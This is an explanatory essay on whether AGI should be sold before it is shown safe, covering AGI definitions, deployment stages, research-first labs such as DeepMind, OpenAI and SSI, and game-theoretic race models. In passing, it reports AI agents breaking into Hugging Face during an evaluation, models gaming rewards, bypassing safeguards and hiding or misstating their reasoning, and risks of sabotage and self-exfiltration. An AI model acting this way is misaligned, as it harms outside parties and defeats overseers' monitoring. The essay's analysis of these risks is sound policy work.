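# Should AGI Be Deployed Commercially Before It Is Shown to Be Safe?

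## What deploying AGI means and what could go wrong

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies are trying to build it, and they sell the AI systems they develop along the way. The debate is over whether they should sell AGI before anyone has shown that it is safe. Few participants deny that AGI could be very useful or that it could do great harm. They disagree about what has to happen before a company releases it to customers, and about who, if anyone, may use it in the meantime.

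Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, at which AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Writers often discuss the two together because an AGI that could do the work of AI researchers might help build something stronger than itself. But they are separate thresholds, and a precaution that is enough for AGI may not be enough for superintelligence.

### When a system counts as AGI

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Ben Goertzel spread the term AGI among computer scientists starting in 2001, according to *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). The term has never had one agreed meaning. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Legg's broader definition, which appears in AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), covers any machine able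 to do the "cognitive things that people can typically do", and perhaps others too.

A system can meet one of these definitions but not the other. Software that did most paid work better than people, yet failed at a puzzle any ten-year-old can solve, would meet OpenAI's definition but not a strict reading of Legg's. A machine of average ability at everything would meet Legg's but not OpenAI's. Legg later described a scale of AGI in an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. It runs from minimal AGI, which handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, through full AGI, which also covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, to superintelligence. *A Definition of AGI* instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI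 is not imminent*, accused Legg of moving the goalposts by asking only for better than typical human performance.

The definition of AGI determines when a rule such as "no sale of AGI until it is safe" starts to apply. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man offered a definition or a test. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg told the Financial Times that month that such declarations were premature. If Brockman was right, OpenAI was already selling AGI and the rule would have applied to it, but if Legg was right, it did not yet apply to anyone.

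AGI Society found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. A numerical threshold would be hard to set because scores can depend on the software around the model. In one result it collected, GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. It scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning intact between requests. The organisers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Legg proposes a more demanding test, in which the system must pass all the typical human tasks and teams of people with full access to its every detail must then search for months without finding a weak point.

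For years, a clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces the clause's changes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. At first, the companies' public statements defined AGI no more precisely than the Charter did. Then, according to a December 2024 report in The Information, a 2023 agreement provided that OpenAI would achieve AGI when it developed systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026, they made OpenAI's remaining payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

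Only the panel resembles something a regulator could use before a release. The Charter's phrase leaves the judgement to the company that wants to sell the system, and the best evidence that a system can earn $100 billion would come from selling it. An alternative is to attach duties to particular dangerous abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons, whatever the system is called. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, takes this approach in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before their own staff use a model widely.

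### From training to published weights

"Deployment" covers several different acts, all of which come after training. In training, a developer uses large amounts of computing power to set a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. In internal deployment, the developer then uses the model itself. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) limits the term to access or use exclusively within the company that developed the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reports that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable systems of their time, increasingly use strong models internally to automate their own research, with limited outside oversight.

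Restricted access opens a system to selected, vetted users. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists some variants the company might use if a model's risks became unacceptable: limiting it to trusted users, running it only in constrained environments, or releasing tools and technologies the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. Public commercial release makes the system available for profit to paying customers or the public, usually through a website or programming interface, while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Publishing the weights goes further, because anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and alter the model.

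| Step | Who can use the system | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody yet, unless someone steals the weights | It can stop training, but the weights remain a target for theft |
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and its own AI agents | It can stop the use |
| Restricted access | Selected, vetted users | It can withdraw access |
| Public commercial release | Paying customers or the public | It can withdraw access |
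| Publication of weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing, once others hold copies |

Training exposes no customers to the model, yet METR judges it much less reversible than internal use or public access, so the right-hand column does not steadily worsen from top to bottom. A company can end misuse by its customers by taking a model off its public interface, but if it stops training a model, it still has the weights, which somebody may steal. Good security reduces that risk, and deleting the weights would end it if nobody had already copied them.

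Withdrawing an AGI system prevents further harm through the product but does not repair the harm already done. It also costs the developer revenue and disrupts every business that relies on the system, so a company may hesitate to withdraw it even when it can.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and anyone who has them can retrain the model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. AI Frontiers puts the cost of doing this to Llama 2, a model that Meta released openly, at about $200 in server fees, a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model from scratch. A leak or theft of the weights has the same result as publishing them, and so would "self-exfiltration", in which a sufficiently capable AI copies its own weights to computers outside the developer's control.

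### Misuse, misalignment and social disruption

OpenAI sorts the ways in which AI can go wrong into three kinds, and most other writers on the subject use something similar.

Misuse means people using an AI to cause harm. After the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, users built a variant named Unstable Diffusion, and people have used it to make fake sexual images of real people without their consent. This abuse depended on the release, because outsiders could not have adapted the model without its weights. Misuse can also happen before release. METR points out that thieves could steal the weights of an unreleased model, and that employees could use a powerful system for their own ends while the public does not know it exists.

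Misalignment means an AI pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. In the clearest recent case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of the company's own cybersecurity evaluations. The models were unreleased (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*), so a ban on selling them would not have prevented the attack. Eighteen months earlier, METR had warned that agents in internal use might sabotage research, copy out their own weights or recruit human supporters, and that some such risks could arise even during training. The Hugging Face attack was narrower than what METR described, but it was still a case of misalignment harming an outside party before the models were released.

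The third kind, social disruption, can happen even when users mean no harm and the system follows instructions. The companion chatbot Replika reportedly had more than 2 million active users in 2023, and a significant share of them used it for emotional support or simulated romance. It worked as designed, and any effect on how people form attachments comes from the number of users. AGI could similarly disrupt employment, on a much larger scale, if employers found it cheaper than staff. Most disruption of this kind would happen only after release, because it depends on wide use.

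Concentrated power is the exception, because a company that kept an AGI to itself could gain an enormous advantage over everyone else without selling anything. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026) contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which that power is spread widely among people, and considers the second much better. As OpenAI's chief executive, he has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but METR, which sells no AI products, also worries about developers gaining immense power in secret.

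Release is therefore a poor time for the only safety check. Testing before sale suits cars, toys and medicines, where the main danger is to the buyer. METR instead compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which societies demand strict security long before anyone uses them. It still considers testing before release probably necessary, since this can prevent many harms by customers. A rule that applied only to sales would cover most of that misuse and much of the social disruption, but not theft, abuse by insiders or misaligned systems operating inside the company.

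### Building, using and selling

Arguments about AGI often treat building it, using it and selling it as a single question, but a person can support one and oppose another. Someone who thinks nobody could control an AGI, even in a laboratory, has a reason not to build it. Someone who thinks competition for customers leads companies to cut corners on safety has a reason to oppose selling AGI, but could still support building it in a public research institute. The claim that society learns from contact with new systems supports letting people use them, but doesn't show that anyone should profit from that use.

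In practice, AI can also be used without being sold. Meta let people download Llama for free, which gave up more control over the model than selling access to a system on its own computers would have. A developer could also keep an AGI in-house and earn money from the medicines or software it helped design. The AGI would then be in commercial use even though no customer had access to it. Selling AGI to customers adds a large number of users, whom the developer knows little about, and income that depends on the release date.

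Refusing to sell a model also leaves the other two questions unanswered. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility starts in training and extends to its own use of models.

### Where things stood in December 2026

By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sold, according to Mills, who drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed that anyone could release those models safely. An Anthropic mathematician publicly presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, using an unreleased research version of the company's model Claude.

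Methods for aligning such systems had not kept pace. Much of the recent gain in ability comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives rewards for passing tests. Mills's sources said that more capable models were better at gaming those rewards, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. They also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it, which weakens one of the main ways researchers monitor them. These are mostly anonymous accounts of systems that outsiders cannot examine, but the companies' on-the-record statements are consistent with them. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to allow for more security work.

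Whether any of these systems counted as AGI depended on the definition. The DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September 2026 to publish essays on AGI, defines AGI as having all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Its directors found that current systems still failed at some basic tasks by that standard. One of those directors, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, expected AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

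The oldest position is that AGI should remain a subject of research until researchers have made it safe. Advocates of gradual release want developers to release successively stronger systems and use what they learn from each to make the next one safer. Others want companies that take safety seriously to compete at the frontier, and sell what they build, to influence how everyone else behaves. Supporters of a moratorium want governments to halt the development or deployment of the most advanced AI until someone has shown that it is safe. Some would let developers build the strongest systems but use them only in-house or open them only to vetted users. Others want companies to deploy AGI promptly, under the rules that apply to other technologies.

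## The case for research first and use later

Most people who want AGI kept in research until it is safe also want it to exist and to be used eventually. They object to companies selling AI first and working out how to control it later. Writers argued for putting research first for decades before anyone founded a laboratory on that idea. DeepMind, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence have since tried versions of it.

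### Good, Joy and Yudkowsky

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one, and thought it might lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote this sentence usually leave out the condition.

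Under this condition, people benefit from the machine only if they can control it. But Good expected the machine to explain how to control it, so somebody would have to build it first and then trust its advice. He also didn't want anyone to wait, and opened his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Barrat connects this claim to Good's worries about war, pollution and the nuclear arms race. But in a 1998 biographical note, Good suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival", because international competition would keep people from stopping a takeover by machines.

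Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, went further than research first in Wired (2000), arguing that some of the research should stop too. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics above all because their products might copy themselves, so that a single laboratory accident could spread without limit. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His essay is relevant to the sale of AGI mainly because he noted that companies were developing the new technologies, whereas governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories. Given the size of the potential market, Joy found it hard to imagine anyone pursuing the new technologies only in national laboratories.

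Joy's model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by a treaty in 1972. He thought inspectors could verify relinquishment in a similar way, though on an unprecedented scale and against resistance from companies protecting their secrets. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published within weeks, dismissed the idea as unrealistic. The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested, because germ weapons never had a civilian market and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing the treaty.

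Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, gave a more technical reason for putting safety research first. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) discusses how designers might give an AI benevolent goals, and *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) explains why ordinary testing might not reveal that they had failed. Suppose developers reward an AI for making people smile. While it is weak, it can earn the reward only by pleasing people, so it looks well behaved. Once it is powerful, it might produce far more smiles by manufacturing tiny pictures of smiling faces. Its goal would not have changed, but tests of the weak version would not have revealed the problem.

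If Yudkowsky is right, keeping an AGI in a laboratory longer helps only when researchers use the time to learn why it behaves as it does. It would prove little if the AGI passed the same tests for another year. He also thought people would have to start training for this work years before anyone urgently needed them.

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014), by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, surveys the field's ideas for societal measures, external constraints on an AGI, and ways of designing one to be safe. A laboratory that holds back an AGI depends on external constraints until the design work succeeds. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that the owners of a confined AGI would be tempted to let it act on its own, because it would then be much more useful to them.

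### DeepMind under Google

Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that for years afterwards DeepMind was under no pressure to contribute to Google's profits. In its best-known work from that time, DeepMind built AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and made it freely available to scientists. AlphaFold is evidence that a laboratory can do a lot of good with narrow tools without releasing anything close to an AGI.

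Hassabis hoped that the last stages of work on AGI would resemble CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member governments fund together. In 2025, he called for a similar international research collaboration, alongside a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor unsafe projects. By then the industry had turned towards commercial products, after OpenAI's ChatGPT became a huge commercial success in late 2022. Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed "in the lab for longer" while researchers did more work like AlphaFold and perhaps cured cancer. He was expressing regret about priorities more than proposing a safety standard, as he named no test that AI should have had to pass before leaving the laboratory.

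By January 2026, DeepMind was central to Google's main products. Hassabis told Albergotti that in an "era of full commercialization" a laboratory has to divide its computing power between serving users and training new models. Commercial pressure also made researchers less free to share their findings. He thought it might be a good thing if shortages of memory chips and other parts slowed progress, because there was so much to sort out before AGI and little time to do it. DeepMind had been free to put research first because Google earned its money elsewhere, and it lost much of that freedom when a rival's product threatened Google's business.

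### OpenAI's founding promises

OpenAI's founders looked to donors for the same freedom. Their December 2015 announcement described a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with $1 billion in pledges. They also wanted to publish their research and see AI spread as widely as safety allowed, so even at the start, their promise not to depend on sales did not commit them to delaying AI's use.

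OpenAI's Charter of 2018 came closer to a rule about timing. In it, OpenAI expressed concern about a race in the last stages of AGI development "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This commitment addresses the risk that a laboratory that waits will lose to one that doesn't. But it applies only to rivals that OpenAI trusts, and it leaves OpenAI to judge their values and progress.

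The Charter also said that OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources". A year later OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, and the organisation came to favour learning from successive releases over waiting.

Part of the older idea returned in November 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman and Brockman had called for AI laboratories to agree to cap the abilities of superintelligence and to put safeguards in place before raising the cap. If every laboratory kept to such an agreement, none would fall behind by being careful. But a cap on abilities would not stop laboratories from selling their systems, so OpenAI could follow the agreement and remain a commercial company.

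### Safe Superintelligence and the argument for waiting

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, left the company in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes SSI as a company with one goal, one product and one roadmap that did not chase frequent product updates or compete for the top of the rankings. SSI's founders promised a business model in which "safety, security, and progress are all insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They still planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

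The argument for such a laboratory starts from the possibility of an irreversible mistake. If an AGI escapes its developer's control, or somebody publishes its weights, nobody can recall it. Most of the benefits of AGI would still be available after a delay, though not to people who die in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of disaster, multiplied by the size of the loss, is greater than the harm caused by the delay. With a loss as large as human extinction, even a small reduction could justify years of waiting. But time alone doesn't make an AGI safer, so the laboratory would have to use the delay to reduce the risk.

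The research is supposed to produce understanding. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. He suggested that the difficulty of getting an AI to learn and pursue human values might be part of the same problem. If so, a basic advance in how AI learns could do more for safety than any number of fixes to existing products. But it would also make AI more capable, so SSI's safety research could lead to dangerous systems sooner.

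Finally, advocates argue that a body with nothing to sell can wait until it understands what it has built. Sutskever said that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them, whereas SSI could concentrate on research and come out only when it was ready. But a laboratory that can wait may still choose not to, because curiosity and rivalry can hurry scientists even without customers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had no customers. It began out of fear that Hitler might get the bomb, but Joy recounts in Wired that it carried on after Germany's defeat, probably because of momentum. Its physicists went ahead with the first test even though they had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, a risk that a revised calculation put at three in a million.

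### Sutskever's change of mind

Patel asked whether SSI still planned to build superintelligence without first selling weaker systems. "Maybe," Sutskever answered. He still saw a lot of merit in staying out of day-to-day competition, but gave two reasons the plan might change. The first was practical. Progress might take a long time, and he guessed that an AI that could learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. The second was that he saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where people could see what it does.

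His main argument for showing AI early is that people cannot imagine it from descriptions. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do is nothing like watching an AI do it, and compared the difficulty to imagining being old and frail. He thought most people who work on AI had the same trouble. He predicted that once AI began to feel powerful, companies would become much more paranoid about safety, and governments and the public would want to do something. He also expected fierce competitors to start working together on safety. "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance," he said, adding that this might affect SSI's plans.

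A laboratory could let people see advanced AI without selling it, by holding public demonstrations or inviting outside experts to use the system. Events in 2026 partly support Sutskever's prediction. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly alarmed by their companies' strongest models, and it did not take a commercial release to alarm them. But the public heard about their alarm mainly from anonymous sources, which is a poor substitute for seeing the systems at work.

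Patel also objected that he could not think of any other field of engineering in which people had made a product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mostly because people used both, noticed the failures and corrected them. One answer, suggested by Yudkowsky's argument, is that this method works if engineers survive the failures and can still change the design afterwards, and with a superintelligence they might not get the chance. Sutskever's own reply was milder. He said he would release even a superintelligence gradually, and that the question was what to release first.

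He also imagined that the first system might be something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who doesn't know very much and would go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would include a period of trial and error. Learning after release would make safety harder to prove in advance, because researchers could test the student in the laboratory but not the doctor it might become. They would have to show that the system would stay safe whatever it went on to learn.

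### Paying for a laboratory that does not sell

When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the company was just focusing on research and that the answer would "reveal itself". SSI had raised $3 billion by then. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, apart from the cost of running its models for users.

Sutskever replied that the gap was smaller than it looked. He said companies with products spend much of their money on computing power for customers and need many engineers and salespeople. Some of their researchers work on product features, and the rest are spread over many projects. He also argued that important ideas have not needed the largest computers of their time. Researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the modern AI boom, on two graphics processors. The 2017 paper that introduced the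 transformer, the design behind today's language models, used at most 64 processors in any experiment.

But Patel pointed out, and Sutskever agreed, that the transformer became the standard design only after others had tested it with more and more computing power. Sutskever also accepted that more computing power helps anyone who wants to build the best system. A small laboratory may therefore find a good idea but be unable to turn it into an AGI or learn how it behaves at full scale. The second problem matters more for safety, because Yudkowsky's example concerns faults that appear only when a system becomes powerful.

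In July 2026, SSI made a deal with Nvidia that would increase its computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said that the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), SSI had by then raised more than $7 billion without releasing any notable models or research papers. This shows that investors will pay for years of research without a product. But because SSI has released so little, outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept safety ahead of capabilities, as its founders promised. Nvidia examined some of the secret research before investing, but it was judging an investment and had an interest in selling chips.

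A month later, there were signs that SSI might soon release something. Gavin Baker, whose investment firm Atreides has a stake in SSI, said the company planned to launch its first model in August. 机器之心 linked this to a post by Martin Casado, a partner at another of SSI's investors, who had just received access to an unnamed model and called it the most important release of the year. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The model could apparently update its own weights while reading a document, which would fit Sutskever's idea of a system that keeps learning after release. Sutskever said nothing, and no report of a launch seems to have followed.

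If SSI releases a language model to compete with Claude and GPT, it will be hard to tell whether Sutskever changed his mind or his investors grew impatient. Investors can wait longer than customers, but they still expect a return. DeepMind relied on Google's profits and OpenAI relied on donations, and both now sell AI to the public.

Public money is the main alternative, and Hassabis's comparison with CERN implies it. Governments could pay for the computers and let the researchers decide when a system was ready. But CERN has never had to worry about commercial rivals, even during the 14 years between its member states' approval of the Large Hadron Collider, its largest machine, in 1994 and the first beam in 2008.

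## Why commercial competition is expected to weaken safety work

CERN could spend 14 years on one machine because it had no commercial rivals. AI companies do have rivals, and economists and AI researchers have worked out in some detail why this should make them less careful. Their argument applies even to companies whose leaders take the danger seriously.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

A company that releases an AGI early keeps the profit, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

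Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing an AGI a year early would earn a company $50 billion but add a 1% chance of a disaster costing the world $20 trillion. The expected harm to the world is $200 billion, four times the company's gain. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion and it still expects to gain at least $40 billion from the early release.

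Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make the same point about losses that exceed a company's ability to pay in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They add that future generations might also suffer, and cannot penalise anyone. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. They often assume that companies care only about profit, but they call this a worst case and do not believe it. Employees and investors also care about the effects of what the company builds, which usually makes it more careful.

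The externality would exist even if only one company were building AGI. Competition gives companies another reason to hurry, because a company that spends longer on safety may lose the market to one that doesn't.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this second reason into a mathematical model. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

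Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so a team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, and a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For a company, enmity can represent how much it would lose by coming second. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

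In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader took full precautions, the follower could win by setting its safety level just below 0.8. That would be worth almost 0.8 to the follower, compared with 0.5 if the leader won safely. The follower would therefore cut its precautions, and the leader would have to cut its own to stay ahead.

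Both sides stop cutting safety when the leader's safety level has fallen to 0.4. The follower would then have to go below 0.2 to win, and winning would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. The leader wins, and the risk of disaster is 60%.

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% risk of disaster. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader takes full precautions.

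At enmity 0.5, both teams would do better if they could enforce an agreement to take full precautions. The leader would still win, and the value of the race would rise from 0.4 to 1 for the leader and from 0.2 to 0.5 for the follower. Without enforcement, the follower would break the agreement, because it could get almost 0.8 by doing so. At enmity 1, the follower would have no reason to sign, because it gets nothing from the leader's success however safe the AI is.

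The model also gives the average risk over all the capabilities that the teams might have. With enmity at 1 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, the formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

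The danger usually increases with more teams and, more surprisingly, with more information. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety, whereas a team without this information has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in.

Both results have exceptions. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and capabilities up to 1, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capability but 42% if they know everyone's. Adding teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

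The 2013 model's result on information also depends on the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model and focuses on rival states. It finds that public information is usually safer than private information, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. Public information is more dangerous only when small leads are likely to decide the race. The 2013 model is therefore a weak argument for secrecy, but the later paper supports its main claim that a close race for a large prize is dangerous.

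### Whether companies would slow down by themselves

Coming first may be worth less than these models assume. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers can learn from a leader's research and often do better than the first company in a market. They also think AI development may be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. Even then, companies would have a reason to hurry, especially if the gap between them was small.

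In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied companies that have to divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grew, each put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, they kept racing even though they expected achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it had taken part, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about AGI while hurrying to build it.

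In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate the effect of competing for the prize from the effect of the externality, which is the harm companies cause but don't pay for. In Gan's model, three companies race from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held them to the research speed that was best for the three jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Averaging over two methods of calculation, Gan attributes 65% of this difference to the contest for the prize. Making companies pay for all the harm they caused would therefore remove only part of the pressure, because each would still want to be first.

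These figures cannot be used to estimate how fast real companies would race, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. With a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's share falls to 44%. In the model, if only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than it would under a rule for all companies.

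*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two firms can change their development speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, they risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium, but racing at full speed whatever the other firm does is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

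The boundaries between racing and restraint depend on how profitable a lead is. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Lasting restraint is impossible if the hazard from racing is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and all-out racing is not an equilibrium if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*. In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

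But these firms slow down only to protect their profits. If a disaster would cost the public far more than it cost shareholders, firms could keep racing at a level of risk the public would not accept. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms cannot see each other's progress, because a firm that advances in secret for a while can build a lead before its rival responds. Openness helps here because the firms can react to what they see, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose their safety levels only once.

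Some evidence also comes from people playing a simplified race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

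The researchers predicted that players facing the 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%, but found no significant difference. In unplanned analyses, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the statistical support was weaker than the paper's title suggests. The setback affected only the player who took the risks, so the experiment tested rivalry without harm to others.

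### How cooperation could change the payoffs

Askell and colleagues describe safety as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 10 if both are careful and 4 if neither is. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and its rival gets 12. Each company does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does.

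Now suppose that a regulator fines any company that cuts corners, lowering its payoff by 3. If its rival is careful, a company gets 10 by being careful and 9 by cutting corners. If its rival cuts corners, it gets 0 by being careful and 1 by cutting corners. It should therefore be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. The fine doesn't have to make being careful the better choice in both cases, as long as the companies have some trust in each other.

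Besides trust, Askell and colleagues list four changes to the payoffs that make cooperation more likely. Companies could gain more when everyone is careful, lose less when they are careful and their rivals are not, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, or lose more when nobody is careful. They could still compete on everything except safety.

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves. The US nuclear industry has the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and helps operators share good practice. People generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a similar scheme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose meaningful penalties.

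Companies could also agree to a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits they make from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model from Armstrong and colleagues to this idea. If rivals benefited from the winner's promise, they would have less to fear from losing, which would reduce enmity. But in the worked example, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 only cuts the risk of disaster from 80% to 60%, so sharing profits would help but would not be enough in a race that close.

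### The safety tax

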